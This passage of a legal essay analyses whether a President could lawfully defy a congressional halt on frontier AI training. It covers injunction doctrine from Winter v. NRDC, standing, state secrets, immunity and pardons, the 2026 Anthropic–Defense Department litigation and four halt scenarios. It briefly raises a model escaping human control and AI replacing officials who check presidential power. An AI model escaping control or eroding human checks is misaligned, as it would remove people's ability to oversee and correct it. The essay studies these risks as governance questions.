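A laboratory might train a frontier model with the President's encouragement even if a statute directly prohibited it. Someone would then have to persuade a court to stop the training. Judges sometimes let a government programme continue even when it is probably illegal, particularly if military officers testify that the country needs it. A court could therefore reject the President's war-powers argument and still allow the training to continue.

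### Sonar off California

In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court let the Navy continue sonar training off southern California without deciding whether it had broken the law. The Navy trains groups of warships there to find diesel-electric submarines, which can run almost silently. A group cannot deploy until its crews show they can track such submarines with active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and picks up the echoes. At least 37 species of marine mammals live there. Conservation groups argued that the sonar could deafen whales and dolphins, give them decompression sickness and drive them ashore. The Navy answered that it had used sonar there for 40 years without one documented injury to a marine mammal.

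Several environmental statutes applied, and some had exceptions for defence. The Marine Mammal Protection Act lets the Secretary of Defense exempt activities that national defence requires, and his deputy granted a two-year exemption in January 2007. The Coastal Zone Management Act lets the President exempt an activity in the "paramount interest of the United States", and President George W. Bush did so in January 2008. The National Environmental Policy Act, which was harder to avoid, requires a full environmental impact statement before a major federal action that would significantly affect the environment. The Navy had written only a shorter assessment, which found no significant effect, and it started the first of 14 exercises the day it finished the assessment.

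A district judge first banned the sonar from the remaining exercises and then, after an appeal, allowed it on six conditions. The Navy contested two of them, which required ships to shut down their sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards (the Navy's own limit was 200) and to cut its power by 75 percent in conditions that trap sound near the surface. A White House council then cited an emergency and approved "alternative arrangements" in place of the impact statement, but the lower courts kept the conditions.

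Chief Justice Roberts, writing for five justices in November 2008, lifted both contested conditions. He did not decide whether the Navy owed an impact statement, because he would have lifted the conditions even if it did. Justice Breyer agreed to lift them but would have kept milder ones until the Navy finished the statement. Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justice Souter, dissented. She thought the Navy should have asked Congress for an exemption, as other agencies had done, and noted that the statement would be ready in January 2009, a month after the last exercise.

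### The test for an injunction

A plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction must show four things:

- The plaintiff will probably win the case.
- Without the order, the plaintiff will probably suffer harm that a court cannot repair later.
- The balance of hardship favours the plaintiff.
- The order serves the public interest.

The lower courts had accepted a possibility of irreparable harm, but Roberts required a likelihood. His stricter standard could hurt a plaintiff trying to enforce a halt. If experts persuaded a judge that a training run had a one-in-fifty chance of killing a million people, the expected loss would be 20,000 lives, but the harm would still be unlikely.

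Roberts decided *Winter* on hardship and the public interest. Senior officers had sworn that crews could not train realistically under the two conditions, and that an interruption of a few minutes could waste days of preparation. The appeals court had called these fears speculative. Roberts replied that predictions about an injunction's effects are nearly always speculative, and that judges should have deferred to the officers' specific professional judgments. He also gave weight to President Bush's finding that the exercises were "essential to national security". He weighed this against the plaintiffs' interest in studying and watching the animals, and did not find the choice close. He said the same reasoning would rule out a permanent injunction even if the plaintiffs won, because a court does not have to forbid every violation of law.

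A President's lawyers would follow this method by filing declarations from generals about a rival's models and asking the judge to let the training continue during the case. Roberts wrote that military interests do not always prevail, however, and two features of his reasoning would help supporters of a halt. First, he pointed out that the plaintiffs' legal claim was that the Navy must prepare a document, not that it must stop using sonar. A judge could therefore enforce that statute without restricting the exercises, whereas a halt forbids the training itself. Second, he thought it relevant that the Navy was not starting a new activity with completely unknown effects. Training a model larger than any before it could fairly be described as such an activity.

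Two older cases support the distinction between a missing document and a forbidden act. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978) the Court stopped work on a nearly complete dam because it would have wiped out a species of small fish, which the Endangered Species Act forbade. (Congress exempted the dam the next year.) In *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982) the Court let the Navy continue bombing practice off Puerto Rico while applying for a pollution permit it should already have had. Only an injunction could save the fish, whereas the Navy could comply with the permit law without stopping. By that reasoning, a judge who found a laboratory violating a halt should order it to stop, since nothing else would carry out the statute. *Youngstown* also supports an injunction, because the justices affirmed one in wartime despite Lovett's affidavit about weapons production.

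### Who could sue

A plaintiff must first have standing. Article III limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", so the plaintiff must show an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists feared that the government would intercept their calls under the 2008 surveillance amendments. Five justices held that they lacked standing because a future injury must be "certainly impending". That rule would probably defeat a suit based only on fear of what an unfinished model might do.

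The plaintiffs in *Winter* included a filmmaker and whale watchers. Their interests were modest but concrete, and a supporter of a halt would have to find a similar interest to sue over.

A rival company is probably the best plaintiff. If one laboratory obeys the halt while another trains with the President's permission, the first could lose customers. The Court accepted that kind of injury as a basis for standing in *Association of Data Processing Service Organizations v. Camp* (1970), when sellers of computing services challenged a ruling that let banks compete with them. But a rival might prefer to ask the President for the same permission, and it would have trouble showing a loss from a classified model that nobody sells.

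People who live beside a data centre could complain of noise or generator fumes. Their injury would have little to do with the danger that led Congress to act, but that may not prevent them from suing. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), neighbours of planned nuclear plants challenged a cap on compensation for accidents. The Court let them sue because the plants would warm nearby lakes and release small amounts of radiation in normal operation. A data centre's neighbours would still have to show that stopping the training run would reduce the noise or fumes, which is doubtful if the company would use the same machines to serve customers instead.

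Individual members of Congress who sued to enforce a halt would probably fail, as they did over Kosovo in *Campbell v. Clinton*. A whole chamber has a better claim. In 2020 the federal appeals court in Washington let the House sue over money that President Trump had spent on a border wall without an appropriation, though the Supreme Court vacated that ruling after the dispute ended. The ruling's reasoning would apply better to a government project that violated a funding bar than to a private training run funded by investors.

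### Deference and secrecy

A plaintiff with standing would next face judges who are reluctant to question security decisions. The government usually cites *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy refused him a security clearance, and he asked a civil service board to review the refusal. The Court held, five to three, that the board could not. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that the President's control over secret information comes from the Commander-in-Chief Clause and does not depend on a statute. But he also wrote that courts have been reluctant to intervene in military affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". A halt statute that required judges to review the government's claims would fit that exception.

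*Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) concerned a proclamation restricting entry to the United States from several countries, most of them Muslim-majority. Immigration law lets a President suspend the entry of foreigners when he "finds" that admitting them would harm the national interest. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for five justices, said the provision "exudes deference to the President in every clause" and declined to examine closely whether Trump's security reasons were persuasive. If Congress used similar words in a waiver to the halt, a President could approve almost any training run. A prohibition with a fixed threshold would leave much less room for deference, because whether a run exceeded 10^26 operations is a factual question rather than a judgment about security.

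The government could also withhold the evidence under the state secrets privilege, which comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). In that case, the widows of three civilians killed in an air force bomber crash asked for the accident report. The Court let the air force refuse without first examining the report. The report, made public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained little about the secret equipment on board. The privilege helped defeat the Detroit challenge to the NSA's wiretapping, and it could stop a plaintiff from proving that a classified training run existed.

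### Immunity and pardons

A criminal ban might deter a President who did not expect a court to act in time, but *Trump v. United States* (2024) weakened that threat. The Supreme Court held for the first time that former Presidents have immunity from prosecution for official acts. The immunity is absolute for a President's "core constitutional powers" and at least presumptive for other official acts, but does not cover unofficial acts. An order to the Secretary of Defense to continue training would almost certainly be official. If the court treated the order as an exercise of a core power, the President could not be prosecuted for it. Otherwise, a prosecutor would at least have to show that the case posed no danger of intruding on the executive branch.

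Roberts cited *Youngstown* a dozen times and based his three classes of presidential act partly on Jackson's. A law review essay, *Power and Immunity in Youngstown and Trump v. United States*, calls this reliance "cynical and disingenuous". The criticism has force, because Jackson used the words "conclusive and preclusive" to warn courts to be careful with claims of such power, while Roberts used them to define conduct that Congress may not punish and courts may not examine. The essay also retells a story from Jackson's memoir of Franklin Roosevelt, who wanted to move money to build an airport for Washington and asked Jackson, then his Solicitor General, whether he might go to jail for it. Jackson offered to go with him, so neither man seems to have assumed that a President was immune.

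The essay concludes that the ruling does not change *Youngstown*'s account of where presidential power comes from. An order to defy a halt would therefore still be unlawful under category three, and a court could still forbid officials and companies to carry it out.

The ruling protects only the President, but a President can pardon everyone else for federal crimes, even before anyone is charged, as Gerald Ford did for Richard Nixon. A pardon cannot cover future crimes, so a President could not use one to authorize a training run in advance, though promising one might reassure a laboratory's staff nearly as well.

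Civil penalties are harder for a President to cancel, especially those that a judge imposes to make someone obey. In *Ex parte Grossman* (1925), the Court held that a President may pardon criminal contempt, which punishes past disobedience of a court. Chief Justice Taft distinguished civil contempt, which pressures a person to comply for the benefit of the other side. President Trump pardoned the Arizona sheriff Joe Arpaio for criminal contempt in 2017, but he probably could not have cancelled a daily fine on a company that kept training in violation of an injunction. An order against the government would be harder to enforce than one against a laboratory, because the Defense Department can plead sovereign immunity against such a fine and judges rely on marshals who work for the Attorney General.

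### Rulings against the government

Courts have nevertheless rejected security claims in important cases besides *Youngstown* and *Hamdan*. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), six justices refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War, and Justice Thurgood Marshall stressed that Congress had declined to give the President the power he wanted. In *Winter*, Roberts supported deference by quoting a line from *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008) that judges do not start the day with briefings on threats to the country. Five justices in *Boumediene* still ruled against the President and let prisoners at Guantánamo challenge their detention.

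Lower courts have also looked for evidence behind the government's claims. In 2021 a judge in Washington blocked the Defense Department from listing the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company. The department had relied mainly on the firm's investments in ordinary technologies and an award to its founder, and it soon dropped the listing.

The government tends to lose when the dispute is about what the law allows, or when its evidence is weak. It does better when officers explain in detail how an order would damage a particular operation. A case about a halt would involve both the legal question and the question of operational harm, and the halt's supporters would want the judge to reach the legal one first.

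### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The closest test involving a frontier developer concerns military use of a model rather than training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began supplying defence and intelligence agencies in 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked it to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

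Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On February 24, 2026, Secretary Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the department's terms. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the company's usage restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to "YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF".

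Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system or maliciously add unwanted functions, according to Just Security. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers manipulation by "any person", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Companies must challenge a designation under the 2018 act in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed one case there and another in California, both on March 9.

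On March 26 Judge Lin suspended the designation under section 3252, and the government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to Anthropic's (2026) brief in the Washington case. On April 8, however, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control of how the military obtains vital AI in wartime. *Winter* involved the same balancing, and a rival laboratory suing to enforce a halt could lose this way if lost sales were its only injury. Todd Blanche, the acting Attorney General, welcomed the order, saying that operational control belongs to "the Commander-in-Chief and Department of War, not a tech company" (CGTN, 2026).

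On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She accepted that the government deserves deference on security and may choose its own suppliers, but found little to defer to. The whole justification was in a four-page memorandum, and the department had since retreated from its main argument, that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticized it in the press. Lin noted that the department had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a threat, and that threatening to invoke the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential. She held that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied the company a hearing beforehand and exceeded section 3252. Anthropic lost its separate claim that the President had violated the separation of powers. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic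 blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude within the meaning of the 2018 act because it trains the model to refuse some tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought its motives were irrelevant to the definition. He had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, since she was applying a different statute. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that he found it reasonable to worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". He also rejected the retaliation claim because he thought the department had excluded Anthropic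 for refusing a contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had foreign sabotage in mind, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

The two courts also differed about the facts. Lin found that the limits on military use existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Katsas believed that the company could enforce them through training. Lin's account of the deployed model seems sound on the evidence she describes, but Katsas was also worried about later versions, and a supplier decides how to train those. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) similarly argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military customer faces. In *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext*, Tuli (2026) wants courts to separate genuine security judgments from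 pretexts, as Lin tried to do.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. It argues that the panel turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that reaches every contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on November 18. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favor since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by November 20.

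Neither court held that a President may override an Act of Congress. The government claimed that Congress had authorized the designations, which is a category one argument, and the words "adversary" and "any person" largely explain why it won in one court and lost in the other. Katsas's way of reading a statute could help supporters of a halt, because if motives do not matter, a laboratory that exceeds the threshold has broken the law even if its reasons are patriotic. The timing is less encouraging for them, since the D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide even on an expedited schedule. Anthropic was also a wealthy plaintiff with an obvious injury, but if a President and a laboratory both want a training run to continue, neither will sue.

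### What a statute could supply

Congress could start by saying who may sue. The review provisions in the FRONTIER Act serve companies that want a halt lifted. A halt statute could also give a right to sue to rival developers, neighbours of data centres, states and either house of Congress. Article III limits this option more than any other, because Congress can create a right to sue but not the injury that a plaintiff needs. The Court said so in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), when it held that thousands of people lacked standing to sue over false terrorism alerts in their credit files because TransUnion had never sent the alerts to anyone else.

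Congress could get around part of the problem by offering private plaintiffs a share of the fines. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has cheated the government and keep part of the money. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), the Court accepted that such plaintiffs have standing because Congress has assigned them part of the government's claim. If the halt statute had a similar provision, an engineer who knew about an illegal training run could sue the laboratory. But the suit would produce fines, not necessarily an order to stop. It would not work against the Defense Department, and the Attorney General can usually have such a suit dismissed. Several justices have also questioned whether Article II lets private people sue on the government's behalf, a doubt that *Slaughter* strengthens.

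A mandatory injunction would deal with *Winter*. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024) the Court held that judges must apply the four-part test unless Congress clearly tells them otherwise, and "shall" may not be clear enough. A wartime price-control law provided that an injunction "or other order shall be granted" against violators, and in *Hecht v. Bowles* (1944) the Court decided that those words still left judges a choice. A halt would need something closer to this:

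> If the court finds that training violates this Act, it shall order the training to stop. The court may not refuse or delay the order because of a claimed military need, except under the waiver in this Act.

Article III probably allows Congress to take away judges' discretion over the remedy. In *Miller v. French* (2000), the Court upheld a law that did this by automatically suspending certain court orders about prisons. Congress may choose the remedy, but it may not tell a judge to find that a particular laboratory broke the existing law, or stop the judge from considering the President's claim that the halt itself violates Article II.

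To speed up cases, Congress could send them to a panel of three district judges, allow a direct appeal to the Supreme Court, and set a deadline for each stage. It used most of that procedure for its 2002 campaign finance law, and the Supreme Court still did not rule until December 2003. An automatic pause would be more reliable. Just as a bankruptcy filing immediately stops most creditors from collecting, a complaint with sworn evidence of an illegal run could stop training for, say, 30 days while the court decided. Competitors might abuse this, so the judge should be able to end the pause early and make the plaintiff pay for a baseless complaint. Article III limits these options only slightly. Congress cannot let most plaintiffs start in the Supreme Court, because the Constitution fixes which cases can begin there, and a plaintiff would need standing even to trigger the pause.

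Closed hearings would let a judge examine a classified run instead of dismissing the case. The FISA court already works in secret, and a 1980 statute sets procedures for classified evidence in criminal trials. To displace the state secrets privilege, Congress would have to mention it by name. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), the Supreme Court held unanimously that FISA's procedure for reviewing secret evidence did not displace the privilege, partly because FISA never refers to it. Article III does not prevent judges from hearing evidence in private. Article II raises a harder objection because *Egan* traces the President's control of secrets to his role as commander-in-chief, and the Court has not decided whether Congress can abolish the privilege altogether. The executive branch also grants the clearances that the plaintiff's lawyers would need. Congress could let the court choose from a standing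 list of lawyers who already hold clearances, but a President determined to protect the run could try to revoke them.

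## The three categories applied to four versions of a halt

Suppose Congress passes an Act that bars any person, federal agency or government contractor from training a model with more than 10^26 operations. Computing used for earlier versions of the model counts toward the limit. The Act also bars federal money for training above the limit and applies despite any other law. It has no waiver and lasts until Congress repeals it.

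A President who orders training above the limit falls in category three, no matter who does the training. The four versions of a halt below differ in how much presidential power remains after a court subtracts Congress's powers, and in whether anyone can sue.

### A private laboratory in peacetime

The country is at peace, and a private laboratory is halfway through a training run when the Act takes effect. The President orders the laboratory to continue because the armed forces will need the finished model.

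The President would argue that deterrence has to begin before any fighting does, and that Jackson's "widest latitude" for force used against the outside world includes the tools of deterrence. A court would almost certainly reject this. Congress's commerce power covers all of the laboratory's business, so subtracting it from the President's power leaves him no authority to override the statute, and Truman lost with a similar argument during the Korean War.

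A shrewder President would promise not to enforce the Act, as President Trump did with the TikTok law. In 2024 Congress made it unlawful for app stores and hosting companies to serve TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it. Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to companies including Apple and Google that they could keep serving the app without liability, citing the President's responsibility for national security and foreign affairs. The companies did so for months. No court appears to have ruled on whether her letters were lawful.

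That episode is the closest parallel to this version of a halt, and it favours the President in practice because courts rarely review a decision not to prosecute. But such a decision does not make the conduct legal. A later administration could still seek penalties, usually within five years of the conduct, so a laboratory would have to decide how far to trust the letter.

A laboratory that wanted to stop could sue, because the President's order would expose it to punishment under the Act. If it wanted to continue, a rival company or some other plaintiff with a concrete injury would have to sue.

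The laboratory might instead challenge the Act itself under the First Amendment. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, examine licensing of AI models and classification of AI research, and conclude that the First Amendment may give some protection to a model's algorithms or outputs without ruling out regulation. If the laboratory won on that ground, it would be free to train, but the ruling would not depend on the President's war powers.

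### A takeover for defence

In the second version, the President sends officials to take control of the laboratory or the data centre it uses, and continues the training run for the Defense Department.

A President cannot gain authority over a subject by seizing the property involved, though his lawyers would say that the takeover turns a commercial activity into a military one, which the Commander in Chief directs. If seizure were enough, Truman would have won as soon as his officials took possession of the steel mills. The Act also forbids the training whether a company or an agency does it, so the President would need to justify both the seizure and the training run.

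A declaration of war would not give the President the power to seize computers. During the War of 1812, the government tried to confiscate 550 tons of pine timber in Massachusetts as British property. In *Brown v. United States* (1814), Chief Justice Marshall held that the declaration of war did not by itself authorize the confiscation and that Congress had to pass a law allowing it. If the President needed an Act of Congress to take enemy property, taking an American company's computers must require one too.

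Some writers would give the President more authority. The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* describes presidential control of AI by executive order as an inherent emergency power, and distinguishes it from Truman's seizure of the steel mills. But the article accepts that Congress can override such an order, and the assumed Act already does so.

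The Defense Production Act would not supply the missing authority. When Hegseth threatened Anthropic with it in February 2026, the lawyer Joel Dodge said that nobody had ever used it to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe, according to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). According to a commentary from the institute LawAI, the Act's compulsory powers were designed for steel mills and tank factories and fit AI awkwardly. The Act's latest extension ends in September 2026, according to the same commentary, so a President acting after that would need another extension.

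A forced takeover is the easiest of the four versions to challenge, because it creates a plaintiff with an obvious injury and a strong reason to sue. Many laboratories rent their computers, so the owner of the data centre could sue even if the laboratory cooperated.

A President who wanted to avoid court would therefore buy control of a laboratory. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* contrasts Truman's seizure with the stakes that the Trump administration has taken in consenting companies such as Intel. The Pentagon has bought stakes in key suppliers without stating a legal basis, and Press (2026), in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes*, thinks the likely justifications fail. The government could also take stakes in AI companies. Trump said in June 2026 that his team would look into having them give the public an ownership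 stake (Buntz, 2026, *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*). Buying a laboratory would remove the party that could sue, but the statute would still prohibit the training.

### A government project in peacetime

In the third version, the Defense Department or the Energy Department trains the model on its own machines. The government has already built part of what it would need. Its Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025, combines the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, federal supercomputers and scientific data into a research platform, though it is not a project to train the largest models. The Alexander Hamilton Society, a foreign policy group, says the executive order that created the mission compares its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project.

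The President would have a more serious constitutional argument here, because nobody's business or property is at stake and the President's own subordinates are doing the work. If the Defense Department ran the project, the President's lawyers would argue that AI training is part of keeping the forces ready and that Congress was interfering in how a commander prepares them.

Congress would answer by citing its powers to support the armed forces, make rules for them and withhold money, the same powers that supported the nuclear test moratorium. A President's argument would be slightly weaker for the Energy Department, because it is a civilian agency.

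CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* asks whether a President can create something on the scale of the Genesis Mission by executive order, using existing budgets and the phrase "subject to available appropriations". Without a halt, the answer would depend on how broadly Congress worded those budgets. Under the assumed Act, no appropriation would be available for training above the limit, so an order containing that phrase could not fund it.

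Writers on a government AI project have mostly dealt with other questions. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) gives reasons the government may want more control, including a RAND finding that companies may need government help to stop a determined foreign state from stealing a model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists research questions about a "US National Project", including how the people running it would realize that their strategy was too dangerous. A statutory halt would take that judgment away from them, and they have the most technical knowledge and the strongest reasons to continue.

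LawAI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* raises a different concern, warning that the government's own use of AI must not damage the separation of powers. A President may be able to direct and dismiss the head of almost any agency, but a discussion published by Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power, points out that no President can fully control the government's civilian employees, who number about three million. AI could reduce how many of them a President needs. LawAI's example is Project Maven, the Pentagon's system for analysing video, which lets 20 people do work that once took 2,000.

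The surveillance programme of 2001 changed because officials refused to sign, and a President with a capable enough model might need fewer signatures. This gives Congress a reason to restrict a government AI project that it never had with warheads. The concern does not prove that Congress has the power to halt the project, but it makes it harder to argue that training a model inside the government is a purely military matter in which Congress has little stake.

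Very few people could sue. One house of Congress might try to enforce the funding bar, though no settled precedent allows it. A civilian employee might have a better claim. Federal law protects most civil servants who refuse an order that would require them to break a statute, and an engineer the department punished for refusing would have a concrete injury. The engineer would first have to go through agencies whose heads the President can probably dismiss, and might win reinstatement and back pay without stopping the training.

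If a court reached the main question, the President would probably lose. The chance of a ruling before the run ended is much smaller.

### A government project in wartime

The fourth version is the same project during a war that Congress has authorized. This covers two situations, and the President's position is stronger in one of them.

In the first version, the armed forces are already using the model against an enemy and need to retrain it. This is close to present practice. The UnPopulist's *The Department of Defense Threatens to Appropriate an AI Company* quotes a *Washington Post* report of tension over how the military used Anthropic's AI in the raid that captured Maduro. If an enemy learned to deceive the model, a commander might need an update within days.

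The assumed Act counts the computing used to train earlier versions, so a model already over the limit could not lawfully receive even a small update. That rule prevents evasion in peacetime, but it would also stop the forces from repairing a system in combat. The President would argue that this interferes with the conduct of a campaign, which Chief Justice Chase placed beyond Congress in *Milligan*. Congress could cite its control of spending and its power to make rules for the forces. But a court would be reluctant to let soldiers die because the Act barred a minor update, and the President would have a slightly better than even chance of winning.

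In the second situation, the President wants to train a new, larger model because intelligence agencies believe a rival is close to a decisive lead. Congress's power over military supply should prevail, as it should for a new warhead. This is less certain than in peacetime because Justice Burton's concurrence in Youngstown left total war and imminent attack undecided.

A plaintiff who won on the law might still not get an order to stop the run, as *Winter* suggests.

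### Whether a rival's training run is an attack

The President's lawyers could strengthen the second wartime argument, and perhaps use it in peacetime, by describing the rival's project as an attack. Lawyers on both sides generally accept that a President may respond to a sudden attack without waiting for Congress.

The main authority is the Supreme Court's *Prize Cases* (1863). In April 1861, after Confederate forces took Fort Sumter, President Lincoln proclaimed a blockade of Southern ports. The navy captured ships that it accused of breaking the blockade or belonging to the enemy. The owners argued that only Congress could start a war and that a blockade was unlawful without one.

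The Court ruled five to four that Lincoln had the power to impose the blockade. Justice Robert Grier accepted that a President cannot begin a war. But if a foreign nation invades or an armed rebellion breaks out, he wrote, the President is "bound to resist force by force" without waiting for special authority from Congress. Grier also wrote that the President must decide how much force the crisis demands, and he treated Lincoln's proclamation as conclusive evidence that a war existed.

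Justice Samuel Nelson, in his dissent in *The Prize Cases* (1863), thought Congress had first recognized a civil war in an Act of July 13, 1861. The navy had captured the last of the four ships three days earlier.

Even the majority's reasoning is of limited help to a President who defies a halt. Grier noted that Acts of 1795 and 1807 already allowed the President to use the militia and the armed forces against invasion and insurrection. Congress had not forbidden a blockade, so Lincoln was in Jackson's category one or two.

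A rival's training run is also very different from the armies, captured territory and battle line "which can be crossed only by force" that Grier described. A foreign laboratory that trains a model at home uses no force against anyone. Governments have often watched rivals acquire dangerous weapons, and the Soviet Union's first atomic test in 1949 did not count as an attack on the United States. When Soviet missiles reached Cuba in 1962, President Kennedy's lawyers chose not to justify the naval quarantine as a response to an armed attack. Congress had passed a resolution supporting the use of arms over Cuba weeks before the quarantine.

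The President could answer that the rival's finished model might disable American defences too quickly for any later response to work, so the attack would have to be stopped before it began. The argument has some force if the intelligence is good and the rival plainly intends to strike. Without evidence of intent, accepting it would mean treating every arms race as an attack, and a President could use it to escape any statute about weapons.

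Even if a court accepted the comparison, it would not follow that a President may train a new model at home in breach of a statute. The *Prize Cases* allow a President to resist force with force. That might support a strike on the rival's data centre, or a defence of American networks with systems the armed forces already have. But training a new model would take months, which leaves time to ask Congress.

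Grier's deference to the President is the danger for supporters of a halt. If judges treated a presidential proclamation as conclusive about whether an attack had occurred, the weakness of the comparison would hardly matter. But in 1863 the war was obvious, and foreign governments had already declared themselves neutral. A court could accept a President's judgment about a visible war without accepting that a secret training run amounted to war.

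### Lincoln and Jefferson on necessity

A President might admit that the training was illegal and argue that the country's survival required it. Lincoln came close to this in 1861. According to the Library of Congress's *Lincoln's Message to Congress*, the new Congress was not due to meet until December, and Lincoln conducted the war for three months without it. He called a special session but set it for July 4, eleven weeks later.

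During those months Lincoln called for volunteers to serve three years and enlarged the regular army and navy, although the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies. In his *Message to Congress in Special Session*, he said he had taken these steps "whether strictly legal or not", trusting that Congress would ratify them. He added that he had done nothing beyond Congress's constitutional power. In August Congress approved his military orders as if it had authorized them in advance, and Grier wrote that this would cure any defect.

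Lincoln also let his generals suspend habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a judge review the detention. Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled that only Congress could suspend it. Lincoln replied by asking whether "all the laws, but one" should go unexecuted, and the government fall to pieces, to save that one law. A President defying a halt would surely quote that question. But Lincoln then denied that he had broken any law, since the Constitution allows suspension during a rebellion and does not say who may order it. The August Act did not clearly cover the suspensions, and Congress did not authorize them until 1863.

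These precedents support acting first and asking afterwards when Congress is away and would probably agree. A halt statute would mean that Congress had already refused. Congress also now sits for most of the year, and its members can reach Washington in a day. It could still ratify an illegal training run afterwards, just as it reimbursed Captain Little and protected the telephone companies, but the training would be unlawful until it did.

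Thomas Jefferson went further than Lincoln. In *Thomas Jefferson to John B. Colvin*, a private letter of 1810, he wrote that obeying the written law is a high duty but saving the country is a higher one, because losing the country through scrupulous obedience would mean losing the law as well. He recalled that his government had bought military supplies without an appropriation in 1807, when war with Britain seemed likely, and that Congress had approved the purchase afterwards.

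Jefferson tested the principle on an imaginary case in which the President could have bought the Floridas at a good price in 1805, but Congress had not provided the money and would not meet for three weeks. He thought respect for the law was a powerful reason to wait. But if the President knew that one determined opponent in Congress would delay a vote until the chance had gone, Jefferson thought he should buy the land and trust the country to forgive him.

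A President facing a halt would compare that opponent to a Senate minority blocking repeal. The comparison is fair if most members of both houses want the training to resume and the rival will not wait. It is not fair if Congress still supports the halt, because Jefferson was describing a legislature that he expected to approve the purchase, given time.

Jefferson did not claim that the Constitution authorized any of this. In an introduction to the *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to John B. Colvin*, Jeremy Bailey notes that Jefferson required the officer to disclose what he had done and accept the judgment of Congress or the people. Jefferson wrote that the officer acts "at his own peril" and that others must judge him by what he knew at the time. A President who ordered training based on an intelligence report that later proved wrong could therefore hope for forgiveness, but only after disclosing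 the order and the reasons for it.

His view is consistent with Jackson's categories because it concedes that the President has no legal power to act. For the same reason, it would have been useless as a defence in *Youngstown*. It is appealing because it allows for a real catastrophe without creating a rule that later presidents can cite.

A President who breaks the law risks less now than when Jefferson wrote. A President now has immunity from prosecution for many official acts, can pardon subordinates, and can classify the evidence. Impeachment remains, but conviction needs two-thirds of the Senate, and a President in a second term will not face the voters again. Jefferson also assumed that the country could still judge the act afterwards. If Congress imposed the halt because it correctly believed a model might escape human control, a judgment after the training run could come too late.

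### The four versions compared

The table gives the likely result if a court decides the constitutional question. The wartime project has two rows because the result depends on what the training is for. The degrees of confidence are rough judgments.

| Version | Category | President's best argument | What Congress's powers subtract | Who could sue | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private laboratory, peacetime | Three | Deterrence needs the model | Everything, through the commerce power | The laboratory if unwilling; otherwise perhaps a rival | President loses; almost certain |
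| Takeover for defence | Three | The takeover makes the training military | Everything, through the powers over commerce, military supply and money | The laboratory or the data centre's owner, unless both consent | President loses; almost certain |
| Government project, peacetime | Three | A commander must keep the forces ready | Probably everything, through the powers to support and regulate the forces and to withhold money | Perhaps one house of Congress or a punished employee | President loses; likely, but a timely ruling is not |
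| Government project in wartime, new model | Three | A rival's decisive lead amounts to an attack | Probably everything, through the same powers | The same few plaintiffs | President loses; more likely than not, but an order to stop is doubtful |
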